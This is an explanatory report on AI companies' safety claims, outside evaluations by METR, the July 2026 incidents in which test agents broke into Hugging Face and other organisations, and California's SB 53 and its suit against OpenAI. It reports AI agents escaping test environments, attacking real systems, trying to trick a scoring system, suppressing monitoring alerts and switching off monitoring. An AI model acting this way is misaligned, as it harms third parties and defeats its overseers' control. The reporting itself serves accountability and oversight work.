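Companies often cite outside testing to support their conclusions, but the term can cover very different kinds of testing. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the testers' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had. METR is unusually open about these details.

In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed experiments that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. The experiments tested whether a malicious user could retrain the model until it crossed a danger threshold. METR made 17 recommendations, but it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI's guidelines determined which recommendations were in scope, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post. OpenAI can fairly say that METR helped improve its methods, but it would be a stretch to say that METR vouched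 for the model.

OpenAI had also reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 earlier that year. Longterm Wiki's catalogue entry *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* praises the report's "unusual transparency" about these constraints. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed some redactions, apparently from the same report, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist". He said none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone.

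For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR had access to the final model, a version without its guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal team again had to approve METR's post. METR understood informally that the team was checking only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But it warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and that readers shouldn't treat the work as "robust formal oversight".

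There is no public evidence that OpenAI ever used that right to suppress a finding, but a suppressed finding would probably leave none. METR takes no payment for assessing risks, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies supply the access and computing it needs, and a company that disliked a report could decline to help with the next one. An approval right also makes testing less risky for the company, so agreeing to be tested is weaker evidence of the company's confidence.

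Anthropic has given outsiders good access to some documents. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the company's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR said it would publish an updated review if changes to the public version materially affected its opinions. Anthropic also let METR review the automated-research section of its August Risk Report months after METR had criticised the same section of the previous one, which is a better sign than hiring a friendly reviewer.

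Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outsiders attack the systems they use to monitor their own AI agents. METR's *Updates* list a three-week exercise at Anthropic in March 2026 and another at OpenAI in October, which a Redwood Research employee joined. METR reported publicly that the testers found new vulnerabilities both times. The companies deserve more credit for this than for most favourable test results, because the findings were embarrassing and public, and the companies could fix the problems.

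### Who found the break-ins, and who said so?

In July 2026 the public learned that AI models from several companies had broken into other organisations' computers during safety tests. Disclosing such incidents is itself safety work, and the companies involved quickly pointed out what they did well.

The first disclosure came from a victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company wrote that its monitoring had caught an intrusion by an autonomous AI system earlier that week. It had removed the intruder and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it didn't know which model was responsible.

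OpenAI didn't know who was responsible either. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July. One of OpenAI's internal tools raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day the company found evidence that its own agents had carried out the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI realised it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

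On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced this under the headline that it and Hugging Face "partner to address security incident". The post says that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true in a narrow sense, but the discovery came about a week after the attack and several days after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly. The post does say that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity when the two teams spoke, but a reader could still think that OpenAI had detected its own models' attack while it was happening.

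Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, because of OpenAI's announcement. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, it reported that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. The two cases compare as follows:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic |
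| Delay before the company knew | About a week | Up to about three months |
| Had the victims noticed? | Yes | Not the two that Anthropic could reach at first |
| Time from finding out to telling the public | One day | Six days |
| What prompted the search | Its own alert, after Hugging Face's disclosure | OpenAI's disclosure |

OpenAI earns little credit for detection and a fair amount for speed. It is less clear how voluntary its disclosure was, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and was working with forensic specialists, who might have traced it to OpenAI. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) write in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that no independent institution would have discovered either company's incidents if the company had kept quiet. This seems too strong for OpenAI but right for Anthropic, whose victims had noticed nothing. Anthropic's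 disclosure was therefore more voluntary, though the company had missed intrusions going back to April and looked for them only after a rival had a similar incident.

Anthropic ended its post by listing ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's. One fair distinction is that its models used an internet connection that a misconfiguration had left open, whereas OpenAI's exploited an unknown flaw to get out. Anthropic also called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fits less well with its own account of Claude Opus 4.7, which realised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Anthropic expressed some optimism that its newest model had stopped once it recognised a real target. This happened in one run, after the model had already compromised the target, and Anthropic acknowledged that three incidents are not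 a controlled experiment.

More disclosures followed in early August. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 attempts by models to compromise real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute was partly responsible because it had deliberately given the models internet access. OpenAI disclosed another break-in, which happened during tests by Irregular, the contractor whose test environment was also involved in Anthropic's incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that the tests used reduced safeguards and didn't reflect ordinary use.

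OpenAI's full report came out on 26 August and included facts that reflected badly on the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several. An alert on 27 June had led staff to agents that were misusing an internal system, and the staff on call decided not to stop the test. A month earlier, another team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company before the report came out, but as Platformer noted, OpenAI was not required to publish this much detail.

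An outside tester's praise can badly mislead people when it is quoted without its limits. On 26 June, the day before that alert, METR praised OpenAI's "extensive monitoring of internal deployments" as a positive sign. But it was describing a different set of systems, and it warned in the same post that nobody could validate such monitoring without deep access to the company's internal systems.

METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page report on the same day as OpenAI's, correcting OpenAI's earlier account of the attack. OpenAI had written in July that its models broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to a test. The outside researchers found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the scoring system worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as honest. OpenAI had called its July findings preliminary, so the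 mistake isn't damning. But the correction matters, because models that try to fool the people or programs checking them are a different problem from models that try to copy an answer. The public got the correction because OpenAI let outsiders read the transcripts.

OpenAI gave the outside researchers only partial access. Three researchers spent a total of six days at the company and had about 1,300 transcripts, according to METR's text in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where its post notes otherwise. But the researchers concentrated on 7 to 13 July, which Greenblatt (2026), under the same title, calls "the period OpenAI defined as in-scope". That excluded 19 July, when OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's own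 cloud systems. The researchers also could not run the model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down. A month earlier, The Decoder reported, METR had proposed that investigators of serious incidents should be able to run the model involved and analyse its training data.

Two members of Congress were less impressed than METR. In a letter described in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report. Representative Greg Casar called the company's answers to his questions "insufficient" because it had not released the logs he asked for. OpenAI had referred him to the METR and Redwood report, among other things. According to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, researchers said in September that the agents had used at least ten more sites that OpenAI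 had not disclosed. If so, OpenAI's account was still incomplete after two months, and the company deserves less credit for its report than it seemed to in August.

Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review of its incidents with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts. At the end of August it was still planning the review. METR's list of updates to early November doesn't include one, but the list also leaves out METR's report on OpenAI, so the omission may not be meaningful. Until such a review appears, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's own account for its comparison with OpenAI.

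### The race to the top and the law OpenAI wants to strengthen

Companies also claim credit for what other companies do. Anthropic has long said that it wants to start a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a safety practice and its competitors feel pressure to do the same. Its main example is the spread of frontier safety frameworks after it published the first.

It is hard to tell how much Anthropic contributed to this, since METR and the governments at the Seoul summit were also pushing for frameworks. Being first probably helped, at least by showing that a company could publish one and stay in business. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it admitted that it had hoped its thresholds would produce wider agreement about AI risks, that they mostly hadn't, and that governments had moved slowly.

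Another difficulty with the claim is that Anthropic widened its exception for careless rivals in October 2024, and OpenAI added an exception of its own six months later. If similar policies a few months apart show that Anthropic raised the industry's standards, they also show that it lowered them. Both inferences are weak, but a company that makes the first should be prepared for others to make the second.

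The incidents of July 2026 provide better evidence of a race to the top, with OpenAI in the lead. Anthropic wrote that it began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure, commended OpenAI for publishing, and encouraged other companies to search their own records. A company's claim to have influenced a rival is much more convincing when the rival makes it. Anthropic's response also supports Stein-Perlman's argument that companies should announce what they do. OpenAI owed its own discovery at least partly to Hugging Face, which had no need to compete with anyone.

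OpenAI's support for regulation is harder to assess. On 21 August 2026, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. The July incidents had not triggered any of the law's disclosure rules. OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, make developers monitor them for serious incidents, and require stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

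OpenAI's earlier opposition was a little milder than that headline suggests. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, it asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have left California with much less say over those companies, but it isn't the same as asking for no rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following month, while an endorsement could still affect the legislature's vote. That deserves some credit, but not a lot, because Anthropic already published most of what the bill would require.

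A change of mind after a disaster can be sincere, and critics who mock it discourage companies from changing their minds. OpenAI's proposal also has some substance, because a rule on models in testing would have applied to OpenAI itself in July. In September the company went further and asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including written notice whenever a model bypasses security controls.

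However, OpenAI has given up little so far by making the request, and it had good reasons to make it. The company was facing investigations in several states, and if SB 53 covered models in testing, its competitors would have to report their incidents too. OpenAI proposed that California define a serious incident as conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition covers the attack on Hugging Face, but it doesn't seem to cover the incident six days later in which agents took over part of OpenAI's own cloud. That incident may have been more alarming for anyone worried about companies losing control of their models. OpenAI will deserve much more credit than it does for the request if California's legislators write a bill that covers such incidents and the company supports it even though its lobbyists could get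 that clause removed.

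## What happens when a safety promise becomes legally enforceable?

SB 53, the law OpenAI wants California to strengthen, requires large AI companies to publish safety rules for themselves and lets the state penalise them for breaking those rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI. But the biggest case so far, California's suit against OpenAI, relies on older laws against dishonest business practices and public nuisances. These laws can apply to a company's safety claims even when no law required the company to make them.

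### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a general-purpose model. Its strictest duties apply only to large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A large developer must write and publish a framework, put it into practice and comply with it.

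The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased weights and the dangers of using its models internally. The law doesn't say how strict the company must be on any of them. A company that sets a very high threshold has still described its approach, and the state can hold it only to the threshold it chose.

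These duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

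A large developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This would answer only one of the five questions about changed commitments, the one about reasons. The company doesn't have to give advance notice, show the deleted text or say what the old version would have required.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it did under the framework, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It can put these in a system card. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

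SB 53 also bans companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they are following their frameworks. It doesn't cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company says it monitors all its agents, but a software fault has switched the monitoring off for some of them. The exception would probably protect the company if it had good reason to trust its records, but not if engineers had reported the fault the week before.

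Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Given these limits, it isn't surprising that the July break-ins did not trigger the rule.

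A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. A company with just enough revenue to count as large earns $1 million in about 18 hours, so the money alone is a weak deterrent. The publicity from a court case might deter a company more.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet these requirements. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, under the framework, the company will assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons ranging from chemical to nuclear, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It will give the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and the tier determines which safeguards the model needs.

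OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gives a tier for any of the four risks. In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026, including with Astra.

OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI did rate the three models under the Preparedness Framework, so a reader could probably work out roughly where Astra belongs on cyber offence from its Critical rating.

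That doesn't work for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it, as the Midas Project points out. It also doesn't work for harmful manipulation, because OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework's main risks in April 2025. SB 53 lists a model evading its developer's control among the catastrophic risks but doesn't list manipulation, so the missing tier for harmful manipulation may matter less under that law.

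OpenAI may have assigned the tiers and kept them private. That would satisfy a lenient reading of the framework, because a promise to assign a tier isn't the same as a promise to publish it. But SB 53 separately requires the company to summarise its assessments under the framework. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it should have summarised the result in the system card. If it didn't do that assessment, it appears to have broken the framework itself.

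OpenAI's best reply would be that a summary doesn't have to use the word "tier" and that the cards cover the same ground in other language. A court would have to compare the documents to decide whether they do. The Midas Project has a better case here than it had over GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI could point to an ambiguous table. If a court agreed that there were three violations, it could fine OpenAI at most $3 million in total.

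### California sues under older laws

Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can take an SB 53 case to court. His office opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the case as the first by a state specifically over the cyberattacks.

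The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, misled the public about all this, and failed to comply with its own internal policies.

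The state claims that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Bonta later spoke of "80 known incidents", which could easily be taken to mean 80 attacks like the one on Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the number comes from OpenAI's own reports and does not mean 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Without a list of the incidents, outsiders can't tell how many were serious.

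SB 53 is missing from the caption, though it could still play a part. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under the "unlawful" part the state can rely on a violation of almost any other law. There are several likely reasons for building the case on general law:

- SB 53 provides only for fines, while under the older laws a judge can also order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits.
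- The attack on Hugging Face was nowhere near a catastrophe as SB 53 defines one.
- SB 53 excuses a reasonable statement made in good faith, but the Unfair Competition Law has no such general exception.

SB 53 also preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so Bonta did not have to use the newer law just because it was about AI. In August 2025, before the legislature passed SB 53, the California Attorney General's Office had already said in *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies* that companies developing AI must comply with the state's existing laws.

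The fine is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to reach the maximum for one violation of SB 53. But courts can count violations in ways that make the total very large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The trial judge had counted each misleading communication as a violation and charged $1,250 for each. It isn't clear how a court would count a blog post that millions of people could read.

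### When is a safety statement misleading?

To win on its claim of misleading statements, the state has to show that OpenAI's words were likely to deceive reasonable members of the public about something that would matter to them. It doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer lost money.

Courts can treat a false factual claim as deception, but not "puffery", the vague boasting that no sensible customer would rely on. In a 1997 case about grass seed, a federal appeals court treated the slogan "Less is More" as puffery but let a claim that the grass needed 50% less mowing go to trial, because it could be measured. Safety claims can be either. In 2015, a federal judge let taxi companies sue Uber for claiming to offer the safest rides on the road, but treated its line about going the distance to put people first as puffery.

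According to the complaint's introduction, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, used test environments strong enough to prevent the models from causing damage outside, and had "appropriate" safeguards. The claim of constant oversight is probably the easiest to test, because records should show who or what was watching the agents. NPR reports that OpenAI has admitted it didn't monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. "Robust" and "appropriate" are closer to puffery, although a court could still treat them as factual if OpenAI described specific protections in the same passage.

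These are mostly the state's paraphrases, and the case may depend on OpenAI's exact words, when it used them and where they appeared. A statement that a test environment was secure could have been accurate for one system in 2025 and false for another in July 2026. OpenAI had also warned for years that AI could carry out cyberattacks. Bonta uses those warnings to argue that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI could use them to argue that it hadn't hidden the danger, but a false claim about monitoring would still be false.

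OpenAI may also argue that research posts and policy documents aren't advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from Nike about press releases and letters defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court held that the state's laws on false advertising and unfair competition can apply when a company makes factual claims about its own operations to promote its products. OpenAI's statements to customers fit that description fairly well, but what it told Congress or wrote for other researchers may not.

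Under these laws, a promise about the future is often a weaker basis for a case than a description of the present. If a company says "we will monitor every agent" and later changes its mind, the state would have to show that the statement was misleading when the company made it, for example because it never intended to monitor them. If the company says "we monitor every agent", the state only has to show that it didn't. OpenAI's 20% compute pledge would therefore be hard to challenge under these laws, even if OpenAI never provides the compute.

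### Public nuisance and OpenAI's reply

A public nuisance is something that interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community or a considerable number of people. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, which is usually judged by weighing the harm against the activity's social value. IBTimes UK reports that California considers the potential harm from unsafe testing greater than the value of that testing.

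This claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI told anyone, so it could succeed even if a judge dismissed all the company's safety statements as puffery. But it may be hard to prove. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for a nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. That paint was already in people's homes, whereas OpenAI's agents got into a limited number of systems, and much of the state's argument concerns what later agents might do to power grids, hospitals or banks.

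According to NPR and other outlets, OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading AI companies have found. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when its agents act against instructions (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). In the parts of his statement that reporters quoted, he didn't say whether OpenAI's earlier claims about monitoring were accurate.

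He is right that other companies have had similar incidents, and Anthropic and Meta have both admitted that their models hacked into systems they shouldn't have. This could weaken the argument that OpenAI was unusually reckless, but it does little to rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own practices, which depends on what OpenAI said and did.

The two sides also disagree about how well OpenAI has cooperated with the investigation. Bonta's office says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with a little public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to.

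Four non-profits brought their own claims under the same Unfair Competition Law in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated four days before the state's suit. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, so OpenAI can't say the non-profits singled it out. Unlike the state, private plaintiffs have to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. An organisation may be able to do this by showing that it diverted staff time to respond to the practice, as the state's Supreme Court accepted for a doctors' association in 2023.

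All of Bonta's allegations are untested. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reported on 23 November that Bonta had repeated the main accusations in his newsletter. No later court filing or ruling appears to have become public by the end of November.

### The promise OpenAI negotiated with Bonta

Bonta already had more direct leverage over OpenAI. In October 2025, the company needed approval from him and Delaware's attorney general for a restructuring that would make it easier for its business to raise money while a non-profit kept control. Bonta did not object, and OpenAI signed a memorandum in return. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, describes the memorandum as binding.

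Under the memorandum, a committee of the non-profit's board reviews the company's safety and security practices. It can require changes and even stop a release that meets OpenAI's own thresholds. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

OpenAI can't rewrite this promise on its own, the way it can rewrite its frameworks. The memorandum also gives the public something like a representative, because an elected official can object to a breach or agree to a change. But people who disagree with Bonta's decisions have to persuade him or wait for another attorney general.

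A coalition called EyesOnOpenAI wants him to do more. In a press release from the Economic Security Project, it asked him to check whether OpenAI's non-profit was keeping its commitments and whether its governance protected adequately against conflicts of interest. Teri Olle, of coalition member Economic Security California, accused the company of "blatant disregard for its nonprofit status". Her group also co-sponsored SB 53, so it has generally favoured tighter rules.

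The July attack exposed a possible weakness in the agreement. The committee's strongest power is to stop a release, but the agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, when there was no release to stop. The committee could still have demanded better test environments if it had known about the problem. It isn't publicly known whether the committee had seen the June alerts.

### Rules outside California

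New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely resembles SB 53. Starting in January 2027, it will also require large developers to publish a safety framework. They will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the maximum fine will rise to $3 million after the first violation.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever they have promised. The code of practice that Meta refused to sign details ways to meet this requirement. A company can use other methods if it shows they are adequate, so departing from the code doesn't by itself break the law. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. For a company with €20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

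On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement that the White House had organised, accepting provisions on internal controls and outside auditors. NPR describes the agreement as nonbinding. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

| Rule | Who decides what a company must do | Who can enforce it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
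| SB 53 | Mostly the company, in its framework | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Courts, using general standards | Public prosecutors, and private parties who lost money or property | $2,500 per violation in public suits |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Mostly the company, in its framework | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
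| EU AI Act | The law, with a code for the details | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord, 2026 | The signatories and the White House | Nobody | None |

The last row is slightly misleading, because a company can get into legal trouble over a voluntary agreement by falsely claiming to follow it. For example, if a signatory told customers that an outside auditor had approved its controls when none had, California could treat this as deception under its general law. A company that signed the accord but made no later claims about it would face less legal risk.

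### Do companies promise less when a promise is enforceable?

SB 53 gives companies a reason to word their frameworks cautiously. Breaking a promise to run a test before every release can cost a company $1 million, a risk it avoids by promising only to consider running the test. A company that wants to do more than the law requires might also prefer to leave the extra measures out of its framework.

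The way the companies organise their documents is some evidence of this. When OpenAI announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers specific legal obligations, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework would still cover "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic had done much the same in December 2025, when it published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described the RSP as its voluntary policy.

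If courts accept this division, the state can fine a company for breaking the legal document but not just for breaking the more ambitious voluntary policy. The companies could also change the voluntary policy without giving the justification that SB 53 requires. That may be why Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause promise, two months after it separated the documents, did not become a test of the law. One reasonable argument for this arrangement is that a company might drop its extra precautions altogether if keeping them exposed it to fines. Still, a reader of the Preparedness Framework could easily think that all of it is legally binding.

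Despite this division, the law still partly covers the voluntary document. SB 53's first ban on misleading statements applies to anything a developer says, in any setting, about how it manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI described a safeguard in the Preparedness Framework that it knew it wasn't using, the state could sue over that description.

OpenAI promised more in one respect because of the new rules. Loss of control and harmful manipulation have their own tiers in its legal framework but no equivalent rating in the Preparedness Framework. The EU's code names the same four kinds of risk as the legal framework and tells companies to define tiers for them, so OpenAI very probably took the structure from the code. Without it, the Midas Project might have had no promise about loss of control to hold OpenAI to.

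Vague promises are also much older than these laws. The White House commitments of 2023 had no legal force, but the companies agreed to things that nobody could check. OpenAI wrote that it "may seek" outside tests five months before California passed SB 53. Anthropic gave competition and weak evidence as its main reasons for dropping the pause promise, and neither had much to do with California's courts. The texts of 2026 show that two leading companies put their more ambitious promises in a separate document from the one the state can enforce, but for these reasons they don't show that enforcement made companies' promises vaguer overall.

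The suit against OpenAI could discourage disclosure more than it discourages promises. According to the Associated Press, Bonta draws on the company's own reports, including one from October in which OpenAI revealed that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A cautious lawyer at another company might read the complaint and advise against publishing anything similar. So far, though, OpenAI has moved towards more disclosure. On 16 September, while Bonta was investigating it, the company published a disclosure framework and promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", as Mint reported. Bonta could reduce the risk to disclosure by seeking smaller penalties for incidents that a company reported itself and the largest for those it hid.

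OpenAI's next system card may show how much the Frontier Governance Framework binds the company. OpenAI can publish the four tiers or explain where the card covers the same risks. It can also delete the tiers from the framework, but if that is a material change, SB 53 requires it to explain the change publicly within 30 days.

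## What would let outsiders check a commitment?

California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but only if someone can tell that the company broke it. The easiest way to make that possible is for companies to write better promises, which doesn't require giving outsiders access to anything.

### Rewriting one sentence

Take the 30-day rule from the Mythos dispute, on publishing a discussion of an internal model's risks. The 30 days begin only when Anthropic determines that the model qualifies, which it can put off for as long as it likes. A version that outsiders could check might read:

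> Anthropic's chief science officer will run the tests in Appendix A within 14 days of the date when 50 or more people first have access to a new model. If the model beats every model on general sale on any of those tests by more than the margin stated in the appendix, Anthropic will publish a discussion of the model's risks within 30 days of that date. The discussion will give that date and the test results. The board may postpone publication once, by up to 30 days, if it announces the postponement and the reason before the deadline.

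In this version of the commitment, a named executive must act, and the trigger is a headcount instead of a judgement. The standard is a set of tests with a margin. There is one narrow exception, and the published discussion must include the dates and results a reader needs to check the rest.

Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February 2026. If 50 people had access that day and the model beat the margin, the discussion would have been due on 26 March. Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April, which would have been 12 days late unless the board had announced a postponement. Under the real rule, nobody can check whether Anthropic was late.

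The numbers in the rewrite are examples, and a company could choose less demanding ones. A promise to publish within a year would be just as easy to check but much less useful. Companies may also be tempted to stay just inside an exact limit, for instance by giving 49 people access for two months. The tests will go out of date, so they belong in an appendix that the company can revise, with notice, without changing the duty itself.

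Optional clauses need similar treatment. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the company specify what would make it consult experts. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve companies, concludes that current frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way to hold companies to account, partly because the wording is discretionary and companies tend to leave the specifics for later.

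### Promises that depend on rivals

Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch recommends a *conditional commitment* for safety steps that achieve little unless rivals take them too. A company would promise to take such a step if it gets assurance that all the other leading developers will. The company would also explain how it could get that assurance.

Suppose two companies are each considering whether to delay a dangerous model by six months. Delaying alone would cost a company $3 billion. If both delayed, each would lose $1 billion in sales but get a safety benefit worth $2 billion, for a net gain of $1 billion. A company that did not delay while its rival did would gain $2 billion by taking the rival's customers.

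| Company's result, in billions of dollars | Rival delays | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Company delays | +1 | −3 |
| Company carries on | +2 | 0 |

An unconditional promise to delay could lose the company $3 billion. If the company can see what its rival is doing, it can expect a conditional promise to gain it $1 billion or, at worst, let it break even. But each company would make even more by promising to delay and secretly carrying on, so the promise is worth little without the second part of Stein-Perlman's proposal, which is about assurance.

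Anthropic's current policy makes some delays depend on what rivals do, but it doesn't include a way for outsiders to check whether that condition is met. Anthropic could name the rivals and say whose confirmation it would accept.

A conditional promise also needs a start date, because two companies that each promise to delay "if the other does" can both keep their word without either delaying. A company could promise that if four named rivals publish the same sentence by 1 March, it will begin the delay on 1 April and let an outside evaluator confirm this every month. Competition law may prevent this, since rivals that agree to hold back products can look like a cartel, so the companies would probably want a government's approval first.

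### What a company can publish without giving anyone access

Anyone can keep a public register of promises, though an outsider can record only what somebody has published or reported. Each entry needs the promise's exact words, its date and deadline, a saved copy of every version and a note of what happened. Stein-Perlman built such a page and asked readers to send him commitments he had missed.

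A register would be more useful if someone asked each company once a year to confirm, correct or deny every entry about it. An outsider's list could show that Rishi Sunak said the companies had agreed to testing before release, but only the companies could have added that they had not agreed to it. If a company declined to answer, readers would at least see that it had not answered.

With each release, the company would also publish a statement of compliance explaining how it met each clause of its framework or why the clause did not apply. Listed companies in Britain already do something similar with the national corporate governance code, under a principle known as "comply or explain".

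For GPT-5.3-Codex, one line of the statement could have been: "Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment: not applied, because we read this clause as covering only models with long-range autonomy." OpenAI disclosed roughly that in a system card note, but it was not required to. For Astra, it would have had to write something beside each of the four risk tiers missing from Astra's card.

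A clause-by-clause statement also makes it easier to enforce SB 53's ban on misleading statements, because each entry is a specific claim about whether the company followed its framework. Lawyers may respond by making the entries vague. A long list of easy clauses that the company met can also hide the one it didn't, so the statement should list any unmet clauses first. The work grows with the length of the framework, so a small company with a short one would have little to fill in.

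The company would also have to announce any changes to its commitment, with its reasons and the deleted text, because neither document is much use if the company can change the commitment unnoticed.

### People who already know

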